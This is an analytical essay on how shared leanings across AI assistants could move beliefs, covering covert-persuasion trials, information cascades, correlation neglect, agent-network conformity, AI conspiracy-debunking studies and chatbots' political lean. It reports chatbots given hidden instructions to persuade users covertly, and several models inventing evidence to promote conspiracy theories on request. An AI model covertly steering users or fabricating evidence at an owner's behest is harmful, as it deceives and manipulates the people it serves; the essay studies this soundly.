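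An earlier test on the same service supports the idea that covert persuasion works only when the topic gets proper attention. Participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health or secretly stressed the benefits. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero. Covert persuasion can therefore work for a time if users spend a whole conversation on the subject.

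In the main experiment, users whose chatbot had hidden instructions were 0.13 SD more inclined to think it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to find it biased, than users whose chatbot had none. They also said they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, but they did not send fewer messages during the eight weeks or report less trust. Switching chatbots would make less difference if every rival leaned the same way.

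Each chatbot in the experiment argued against its user's view, so some argued for basic income and others against it. Companies with a shared incentive would instead argue the same side to everyone, including people who already agree and whose views can't shift much further. The 0.034 SD may therefore overstate the average effect of a campaign in one direction that is otherwise equally persuasive.

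### The missing influence

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI could persuade people in ordinary life as well as it does in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, yet they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used AI to text with voters, and only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied. Foreign operations that used ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach.

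The text-message figure shows how much persuasion depends on attention. Even if the AI moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average shift among the people targeted would be 0.17 points. Simon also regards attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful but hardly transforms politics.

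The election results are weaker evidence. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, so a four-point error could easily hide an effect of one point in either direction. Most of the AI-generated adverts also lacked the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

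Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise doubts that AI yet out-persuades professionals in the real world, but adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than those in mathematics or cybersecurity. Tadepalli's argument concerns people who use AI to send messages, and he leaves aside an AI that controls a platform and can slant its recommendations. The owner of a popular assistant does not need to buy attention, because users already come to the assistant for answers.

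### How far the small effect carries over

The eight-week experiment is the best available evidence on covert persuasion in ordinary use, but it covers only one topic, basic income. Assistants also get few chances to persuade people about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for advice on how to vote. The researchers expect even smaller effects on subjects more polarised than basic income. The ten shopping assistants get many more chances, because their users raise the subject themselves and want a recommendation. Their case is closer to the social media test, although a bias of two extra recommendations in a hundred is much weaker than an instruction to argue one side throughout.

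Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use. A longer experiment would have found much the same effect if people's views settle within a couple of months, but a larger one if a small part of each push is permanent. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so they did not measure how long that effect lasted.

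A determined company could make a chatbot more persuasive than this one. Velez and colleagues changed only its instructions, while Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 per cent. But the methods in that study also made the models less accurate, and users would notice more forceful arguments more easily. The eight-week experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics.

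The biggest gap is that only one system pushed participants. They could still read the news, talk to friends and use other chatbots, none of which had the same hidden instructions. Under the averaging formula, a person's shift would stay the same if every other chatbot leaned the same way. On Zaller's account, it would grow because fewer sources would supply the other side. An experiment could test these predictions by giving each participant three assistants and randomly varying how many lean the same way. The test that reranked Facebook, Reddit and X together comes closest, but its new rankings were designed to calm people rather than sell them anything.

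## Information cascades and false confirmation

Ten assistants that lean the same way could move a user further than a single assistant would, because people copy each other's choices without knowing the reasons for them and often count repeated reports as separate evidence.

### Copying earlier choices

In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those before them and ignore what they themselves know. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that cascades can start even when everybody reasons perfectly and nobody wants to conform.

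Suppose thousands of people own the same five-year-old phone, and the model is equally likely to start failing soon or to run for years. The owners decide one after another whether to replace their phones. Each owner forms a private impression from how her phone behaves and what her assistant says, and this impression is right two times in three. She also sees what earlier owners did, but not why.

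An impression that is right two times in three doubles the odds of whatever it favours. The first owner follows her own impression. The second owner can infer that impression from the first owner's choice, and if her own disagrees, the two cancel out. We assume that an owner who faces such a tie follows her own impression. The table shows what an owner does when her impression favours keeping the phone.

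| Lead of "replace" among earlier owners | Odds that replacing is right, from their choices | Odds after her own impression | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Keep |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Keep |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Replace |

Once replacements lead by two, an owner replaces her phone regardless of her own impression. Her choice therefore gives the next owner no new information, so the next owner faces the same odds and also replaces her phone. Even if a thousand owners follow, their choices add no information to the initial lead of two.

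To find how often the crowd goes wrong, take the owners in pairs. If a pair disagrees, the next pair starts afresh. If a pair agrees, everyone follows. With accuracy *q*, both members of a pair are right with probability *q*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *q*)², so the crowd settles on the wrong option with probability

*(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)*

If each person's private signal is right two thirds of the time, and people follow their own signal when the evidence is tied, a cascade has a 20 per cent chance of settling on the wrong answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when tied, which wastes information and raises the chance to 29 per cent. But *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports experiments in which about 85 per cent of tied participants followed their own signal.

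### A nudge that nobody notices

Now suppose the phones will in fact last, and every assistant leans slightly towards a purchase. The owners' impressions are then right only 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this, so everyone reasons as before.

| If the phones will last | Without the nudge | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who go wrong if each decides alone | 33% | 40% |
| Chance that a crowd settles on the wrong choice | 20% | 31% |
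| Chance that a very large crowd goes wrong if everyone also shares her impression | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Copying makes the nudge about one and a half times as powerful, since a loss of 7 points in accuracy adds 11 points to the crowd's risk of error. A loss of 2 points would raise that risk modestly, from 20 to 23 per cent, and owners still do better by copying than by deciding alone. The last row shows that the damage occurs because owners see each other's choices but not the impressions behind them. If owners could see each other's impressions, the evidence would keep accumulating, and a nudge would mislead a large crowd only if it made most impressions wrong.

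If the phones are about to fail, the same lean makes the crowd more accurate. If the gain in accuracy equals the loss in the other case, the risk of error falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Averaged over both cases, crowds make hardly more mistakes than they would without the lean, but about 60 per cent of them buy, compared with 50 per cent without it.

Separate crowds tend to reach different results when they have no shared influence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people in several isolated music markets could see what others in their own market had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was only weakly related to its popularity in another. Crowds that formed independently in a hundred towns would likewise make mistakes in both directions, and many of these would cancel out nationally. A bias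 shared by all the assistants would push every town in the same direction, so fewer mistakes would cancel out.

The 2021 survey also describes "fashion leaders", whom others believe to be better informed. If the first person's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers to it, and so does everyone after, so the whole crowd relies on a single signal. An assistant could have the same effect if people ask it first and trust it slightly more than their own judgement. The ancient Jewish high court, the Sanhedrin, avoided a similar problem by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority. A phone owner can do much the same by making up her mind before she asks the assistant.

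### How long cascades last

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns containing different mixtures of balls. In each sequence, six people each saw one ball drawn from an urn they could not identify. They then guessed in turn which urn it was, after hearing the earlier guesses, and earned money if they were right. The ball indicated the correct urn two times in three, as in the phone example. Goeree and colleagues counted cascades that formed and lasted until the sixth guess in 64 per cent of the 45 sequences, and cascades that formed and then broke in another 27 per cent.

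Six people are too few to show whether cascades last. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. When someone broke a cascade, their own signal contradicted it 84 per cent of the time, so the break gave later participants real information.

After a wrong cascade broke, however, the next one was wrong again in just under four-fifths of cases. Correct cascades flipped to the wrong answer less than 6 per cent of the time, so the crowd slowly improved on balance. Cascades lasted much longer when signals were more accurate. In one extra session with signals that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 cascades survived to the twentieth person.

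Most people seem to trust their own judgment more than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. In the phone example, an owner whose own impression contradicts a lead of two is exactly at that threshold, which may be why so many real cascades break. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute Weizsäcker's estimates in a comment on his paper. But Goeree and colleagues' long sequences also suggest that people copy less readily than the theory predicts, which would make a shared nudge weaker than the 31 per cent figure implies.

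Participants in these experiments knew how accurate their signals were, whereas the phone owners don't know that theirs have become less accurate. Researchers could test the effect of this difference by secretly removing a few balls of one colour. People may also fall into cascades of not buying, even though purchases are easier to see than decisions to keep an old phone. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck let participants see how many predecessors had invested but not how many had declined. Some groups still fell into cascades of not investing, which the theory had ruled out.

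### New public information

Even a rational cascade is easy to break, because it depends on little evidence. Suppose a magazine tests the phones and reports that they will last, and its report is only as reliable as one owner's impression. The odds in favour of replacing fall from 4:1 to 2:1. An owner whose own impression favours keeping her phone now faces even odds, so she keeps it, however many people have already bought a new one.

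Occasional public reports can make a large difference. In simulations by Bikhchandani and colleagues with signals that were right three times in four, people were in a correct cascade by the thousandth person 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public report per thousand people raised this to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent.

They also describe a possible real example among 84 farmers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid maize yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of farmers growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 per cent because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse.

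The phone owners may have more trouble correcting a mistake than the villagers, who could taste the maize. Someone who has replaced her phone never learns how long the old one would have lasted. Public reports help only if they are independent and accurate on balance. If the magazine's journalists consult the same assistants, their report may repeat the bias.

### Counting one source three times

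A person can also be misled without copying anyone, by asking several chatbots. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her phone needs replacing. Three chatbots tell her that it does, but all three rely on the same article, which is strong enough evidence to double the odds. Her odds should go from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67 per cent. If she treats the three answers as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect, she doubles the odds three times and reaches 8:1, or 89 per cent.

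Counting the same evidence more than once also enlarges small pushes. An article that should move a user's confidence from 50 to 52 per cent would move it to 56 per cent if she counted the article three times, and to 69 per cent if she counted it ten times. A push too small to matter when it comes from one assistant can therefore matter to someone who checks several.

Agreement among chatbots misleads people much more when the chatbots share a source than when they share only a slight bias. In each row of the next table, three chatbots recommend replacing the phone, and the user believes that the chatbots are independent and that each is right two-thirds of the time.

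| How the three chatbots reached their answers | What the user believes | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independently and without bias | 89% | 89% |
| Independently, but each recommends replacement in 73% of cases where it is needed and 40% where it is not | 89% | 86% |
| By repeating one unbiased source | 89% | 67% |
| Independently, but each recommends replacement in 95% of cases where it is needed and 90% where it is not | 89% | 54% |

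A small shared incentive does not by itself make the chatbots' agreement worthless, but a large one does, because they would have agreed almost regardless of the phone's condition. Language models often give the same wrong answers and draw on the same web pages, so a shared bias and a common source are likely to occur together.

### Testing for double-counting

Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* that many people double-count shared information even in a fairly simple laboratory task. Participants estimated a hidden number from four reports based on computers' draws. In one condition the reports were independent. In the other, the first report gave one computer's number and the other three each averaged that number with a new one, so the first number appeared in all four reports.

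In one round of a follow-up version, the computers drew 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Participants who received these four numbers gave a median estimate of 75. The other group received 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, where each of the last three numbers is the average of 810 and one of the other draws. Someone who knows this can work out the original draws. Someone who just averages the four reports counts 810 repeatedly and gets 442. The group's median estimate was 208.5, well above the right answer but less than halfway from there to 442.

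Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. With tripled payments, the median for overlapping reports was still 0.65, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds. A statistical model sorted participants into three types, with about 14 per cent close to the right method and 69 per cent close to full double-counting.

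People can avoid double-counting shared evidence when they notice the overlap. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero, although individual scores varied widely. Most participants had the mathematical skill to solve the harder version too, and *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects on their beliefs. A chatbot that names its sources might therefore help users discount repeated evidence. But the participants had the information they needed to correct for the overlap, whereas someone comparing two chatbots usually can't tell whether both were trained on the same text, even if each lists the pages it consulted.

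*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* presents a model in which an owner of several news outlets exploits readers' neglect of correlation by choosing how closely the outlets' reports are correlated. In the model, breaking up the company always benefits readers, even if all the new owners share the old one's bias. This suggests that ten companies with a shared incentive are less dangerous than one hidden operator running ten assistants. However, when readers neglect correlation, owners with more diverse interests might provide less informative news, so adding a company with the opposite bias may help less than it would if users were fully rational.

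### Repetition among friends

People also hear the same evidence repeatedly through each other. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models a network of people who keep exchanging opinions and fail to allow for repetition. In the model, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as on the accuracy of her information.

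Suppose four friends have equally good information. Ann, Ben and Carla each listen to themselves and to Dora, while Dora listens to all four. In the first round, it is sensible for each of them to average the opinions they hear. But if they keep doing this, they give Dora's opinion too much weight, because it comes back to her through the others in later rounds. Eventually all four agree, and Dora's original opinion accounts for 40 per cent of the result when it should account for 25 per cent. If an assistant had raised only Dora's original opinion by 5 points, the group would end up 2 points higher instead of 1.25.

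An assistant that talks to everybody but learns from nobody would be even more influential. If people kept averaging its fixed opinion with their own, they would all eventually adopt it. With ten such assistants, each equally influential, people would settle on the average of the assistants' opinions, including the component those opinions have in common. This result is an upper limit, because real people meet new evidence and stop discussing phones long before they all agree.

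*Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) applies a similar idea to politics. In its model, a biased newspaper sends voters a report that favours the government, and the voters share what they know on social media without accounting for the newspaper's influence on all of them.

### Populations of AI agents

In three studies from 2026, researchers simulated how opinions spread among AI agents that read each other's output. The researchers did not measure people, but the findings would matter directly if agents came to shop or negotiate for people.

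*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulated runs on networks of 18 to 42 agents, using four models and 55 policy statements. When one agent had instructions to argue for a statement, the others' average opinion generally moved towards it over ten rounds. When two agents argued opposite sides, opinions ended close to what the model would have said without any discussion. This resembles Zaller's account of one-sided and two-sided messages. Agents with no instructions to persuade also passed the influence on, though opinions relayed this way had less effect than those that came directly from the persuader.

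Persuasion was sometimes less effective in a denser network. With a single persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of agents moved clearly towards its position in the sparser networks, compared with 22 to 52 per cent in the densest one.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied whether a majority can overrule an agent's own leaning. They placed 50 copies of a model in a group, gave each copy one of two opinions, and repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which it supported. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion fitted the formula

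*P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])*

where *m* runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning.

For example, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time. So a group that starts evenly divided will tend to settle on the first opinion, but one that starts with a large majority for the second can keep that majority for a long time.

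About 60 per cent of the opinion pairs tested on Google's Gemini could trap a group in this way, compared with about 30 per cent for ChatGPT. In other cases, the starting point did not affect the outcome. For example, groups of Google's Gemma 3 agents always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned" because it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start, but that other opinion is not necessarily better.

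Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, the group adopted a new opinion and kept it after those agents were removed. The paper's abstract warns about small numbers of hostile agents, but the 35 in this experiment made up about 41% of the combined group.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of groups of AI agents. Pairs of agents within a group repeatedly chose one of two words and scored points for matching. In a group, individual preferences could grow stronger, reverse, or appear where none had existed. For instance, agents running Meta's Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

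Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every group of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In the human cascade model, a crowd of any size still makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time. A very small preference could therefore decide the outcome among large numbers of agents, although, unlike phone owners, these agents scored points for agreeing.

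In all three studies, each group consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show what happens when rival companies' agents mix. Different models did not always amplify a lean in the same direction. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents' leanings were nearly identical. If shopping agents behaved like this, interaction could strengthen the lean towards purchases in one company's agents and reverse it in another's, and the common component might shrink.

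## When systems agree because they are right

Chatbots from rival companies also push people in the same direction when they all tell the truth. Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, put eleven myths to the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked about each myth twice, once as a curious sceptic and once as a believer in the myth who wanted supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The study did not test whether such answers change minds, but if they do, all three chatbots push people towards vaccination.

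This push would be a common component, like the shopping assistants' 2 points towards a purchase. Having an interest in a conclusion does not prove bias. All five researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines. That is a reason to check their work, but it does not make vaccines less safe.

Ten thermometers that all read 38 °C may be right, or they may come from a factory that sets them all 2 degrees too high. Comparing them with one another can't show which. Moving them into colder water shows whether they respond to temperature, but thermometers that always read 2 degrees too high would pass that test. Putting them in melting ice would expose the error, because melting ice is known to be at 0 °C.

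Comparing chatbots with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share, so finding one takes an outside check. For many questions, that check can be the eventual outcome, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. If the ten assistants each estimate how likely a phone is to fail by spring, anyone can later count the failures and compare them with the estimates.

### Four criteria

Many questions will not settle themselves so conveniently. For these, four criteria can separate shared knowledge from some kinds of shared bias.

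| A push that comes from knowledge should | Bias this can expose | Bias this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| change when the evidence changes | A fixed position | A constant tilt added to answers that otherwise follow the evidence |
| survive a reversal of the owner's incentive | A lean that earns the owner money | A lean from training text or from the people who rated the answers |
| rest on reasons the user can check | Flattery, false claims and bare authority | A one-sided choice of true reasons |
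| not appear on value questions that have no factual answer | A preference presented as information | A lean confined to questions of fact |

A belief can fail a criterion and still be true. A health assistant whose owner profits when people stop smoking might drop its warnings if the owner profited from smoking instead, but smoking would still cause cancer. The criteria concern why the systems agree, which determines how strong their agreement is as evidence.

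### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known study of AI moving people towards the truth. Across two main experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect was almost as large two months later, whereas more than half of the political effects described earlier had faded within one month.

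Other researchers have since tested harder cases. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) limited the topic to COVID-19. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, which people discussed while the news was still fresh. The original team repeated its experiment with GPT-5.2 in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026).

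| Trial | Extra fall in belief compared with control (0–100 scale) | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first experiment | 16.8 points | 1.15 |
| 2024, second experiment | 12.3 points | 0.79 |
| 2024, supplementary test on less attentive participants | 11.0 points | 0.53 |
| 2026, GPT-5.2 | 13.1 points | 0.88 |
| 2026, COVID-19 theories | 7.9 points | 0.63 |
| Assassination attempt | not given in points | 0.38 |

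The five results in points average about 12, with or without weighting by precision, though they vary more than chance would explain. Points are safer to compare than SDs, because the papers calculate SDs differently. Even so, every trial found a larger effect than is usual for efforts to debunk conspiracy theories. PsyPost reports that Stasielowicz pooled 273 results from debunking of all kinds and found an average of 0.16 SD.

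At first sight, the dialogues do well on the criterion of reasons. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed one feature of the conversation at a time. An ordinary dialogue with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points, but when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did halving the length of its replies, but the experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

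Participants were not simply deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in how much dialogues with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs when they presented the AI as a human expert. In the COVID-19 trial by Ballot and colleagues, the AI lowered belief by 13.8 points when people believed it was human, compared with 7.9 points when they did not.

However, people do not necessarily check the reasons they are given, even when they could. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 conversations as true, but participants had no such help. When Costello and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for or against a conspiracy theory, it lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. More than a quarter of its claims in favour were false,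 yet participants rated those arguments as stronger than the arguments against. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Under the third criterion, it is therefore clear that the dialogues work mainly through evidence, but much less clear whether that evidence leads people towards the truth.

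Nobody has tested whether the push would survive a reversal of an owner's incentive, but the same experiments ran a similar test by reversing the instruction. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each moved people by 16 to 25 points in whichever direction the researchers chose. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. AI companies have no obvious reason to care what people think about the moon landings, so a shared incentive probably does not explain why their chatbots refute such theories. But an owner who stood to gain from such a theory could apparently get three of these four models to promote it by adding a few lines of text.

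On the first criterion, the evidence is encouraging but limited. About one participant in 80 in the 2024 experiments had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo was also instructed to argue against these beliefs, but participants' confidence in them did not fall significantly. The effect differed from that on other beliefs by about 21 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 33). Very few people were in this group, and making the comparison requires already knowing that MK-Ultra was real.

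An AI can also shift beliefs further than the evidence supports. In the first 2024 experiment, discussing one conspiracy theory with the AI slightly lowered belief in others it had never mentioned. After the first attempt on Trump's life, the AI gave people facts and also encouraged caution, which is sensible when few facts are available. Two months later, the people who had talked to it were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt. Most such theories are false, so this general suspicion will usually help, but it would also make people doubt a true one.

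A better test would vary the evidence. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it in the United States after reports linked it to bowel obstruction in infants. An investigator could disguise the vaccine's name, show chatbots the early safety data, and then add the later reports. A chatbot that follows the evidence should then rate this vaccine as riskier without changing its answer about the measles vaccine, while one that has merely learned to defend vaccines would hardly change its rating.

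The fourth criterion is easy to apply here because whether the moon landing happened is a question of fact. It would become relevant if chatbots went from telling people that vaccines are safe to telling them that governments should require vaccination.

### The political lean of chatbots

Agreement among chatbots is harder to judge in politics. Researchers usually measure a model's lean by asking whether it agrees with a list of political statements. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use the formula

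*lean = (R − L) / 2*

where *L* is the share of left-wing statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and *R* is the same for right-wing statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70 per cent of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, while for right-wing statements the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. Then *L* is 0.5, *R* is −0.3 and the lean is −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would score zero.

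In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) applied a similar formula to eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, using the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. All eight leaned left on economic questions, with scores from −0.57 to −0.92, and towards personal freedom rather than authority on social ones, with scores from −0.25 to −0.81. These figures probably exaggerate the lean, because the models had to agree or disagree with every statement. The result also depends on language. GPT-4.1 mini's scores changed by about 0.5 on both scales when the researchers asked in Czech instead of English.

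The questionnaire can also exaggerate a model's lean. There is no documentation of how it was developed or tested, and some of its statements are loaded. Faulborn and colleagues therefore compared it with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They varied the wording in 30 ways and left most answers open-ended. GPT-3.5 showed a smaller lean on the survey questions than on the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The paper's title suggests a small lean overall, but Faulborn and colleagues call the lean of models trained to follow instructions "considerable". The most biased of these models were about halfway between neutral and the far left.

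Larger models seem to lean further left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave a handful of open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. On a scale where 0 per cent is the centre of the parliament's seating order and 100 per cent is the leftmost party, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9 per cent, those with 32 billion averaged 14 per cent, and the largest averaged 22 per cent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among seven models in 14 languages, with exceptions such as Turkish and Slovenian. Faulborn and colleagues found little effect of size, but they mostly compared models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, plus one with 40 billion, so they may have missed a difference that appears only in larger models.

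All these scores depend on where one places the centre. On the same German scale, the parliament that voters elected in 2025 sat 37 per cent to the right. The measurements also date from 2025, and companies have since released newer models, so the scores may not describe the chatbots people use in late 2026.

### Why the chatbots lean the same way

Exler and colleagues suspect that one cause is the text that models learn from. However, Faulborn and colleagues found that base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as assistants, were close to neutral on average. This points to the later training as the cause, although the evidence from base models is shaky because the same base version of Llama looked moderately left-wing with one introductory phrase and strongly right-wing with another.

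The later training reflects companies' rules and the opinions of the people who rate answers. If owners' politics determined the lean, we would expect it to shrink when an owner objects to it. Meta said in 2025 that leading models had historically leaned left and that it aimed to remove bias from its Llama models. Yet Löhr and colleagues found that Llama 4 scored −0.92 on economic questions, the same as Llama 3.3, although its social score moved from −0.81 to −0.61. An aim to be neutral is weaker than an incentive to lean right, but this is the closest thing to a reversal test, and most of the lean remained. It is technically possible to change the lean, since Gurgurov and colleagues shifted models' answers in several languages by adjusting the models' internal activity.

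A third explanation is expert consensus. On climate change and vaccines, accurate answers contradict claims that are more common on the far right. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites research in which training models to be more truthful increased their left lean. He argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because honesty means following scientific evidence and harmlessness means avoiding prejudice, exclusion and injury, which he sees as mainly progressive concerns. He concludes that people who want to remove the lean are arguing against making AI safe.

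Hagendorff himself notes that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that AI companies' guidelines leave these out. This supports the main objection, because it means the lean comes partly from a choice about which values to include and isn't inevitable. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person will not accept that supporting abortion rights makes a model harmless.

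His argument from honesty has limits too. Expert opinion does not always favour the left. Most economists, for example, are sceptical of rent control. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a study in which larger models leaned left on climate but right on law and order. GPT-4 counts against the word "inevitability", because OpenAI trained it to be helpful and safe, yet it scored near the centre on the better questionnaire. A weaker version of the argument is still convincing. When one party rejects the evidence on a factual question, a company that wants truthful answers has to accept that those answers will look partisan.

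The political lean is easiest to judge by the fourth criterion. One of the survey's statements is that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. Facts about poverty and taxation are relevant, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about the government's duty. Some philosophers believe that such questions have right answers, but there is no agreed way to check them. Shared knowledge of the facts therefore cannot fully explain why models from many companies lean left on such statements.

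Researchers could also test whether larger models lean further left because they know more, by scoring factual questions and value questions separately. If greater knowledge is the cause, the difference between larger and smaller models should appear mainly on the factual questions. If the difference is just as large on the value questions, greater knowledge is a poor explanation.

The first criterion cannot be applied yet, because these studies did not repeat their questions with changed evidence. Forecasts would be a fair test. An investigator could ask chatbots to predict the effects of a new minimum wage or a tax cut before either takes effect. If their errors turned out to favour the left more often than the right, readers on both sides could see it.

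One also cannot apply the third criterion to a questionnaire that asks only for a verdict. Exler and colleagues even told their models never to explain themselves. More importantly, none of these studies measured whether users' political views changed, so they don't show that a model whose answers lean one way also moves its users that way. A chatbot that leaned left when forced to choose could still give both sides in an ordinary conversation.

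### What agreement costs

Agreement can do harm even when every system honestly reports the best available evidence. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused most cases, and their colleagues took years to accept this. Chatbots trained on the textbooks of 1980 would have told every patient and medical student the same wrong thing, with no commercial motive and with real sources they could have cited on a question of fact. They would have changed their answer when the evidence changed, but someone first had to doubt the textbooks enough to look for new evidence.

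Suppose a consensus is wrong, 50 researchers doubt it, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding the decisive evidence. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If chatbots win over 27 per cent of the doubters (the share who crossed the midpoint in the first 2024 experiment), about 36 remain and the chance falls to 30 per cent. If only ten remain, it falls to just under 10 per cent.

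Persuasion may also remove the more useful doubters, those who would respond to new evidence, and leave mostly those who would not. Using data from that 2024 experiment, *Just the Facts* reports that the dialogues worked better on people who were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, by about 3.7 points per SD of that trait. But participants described this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so having changed their minds may have affected their answers.

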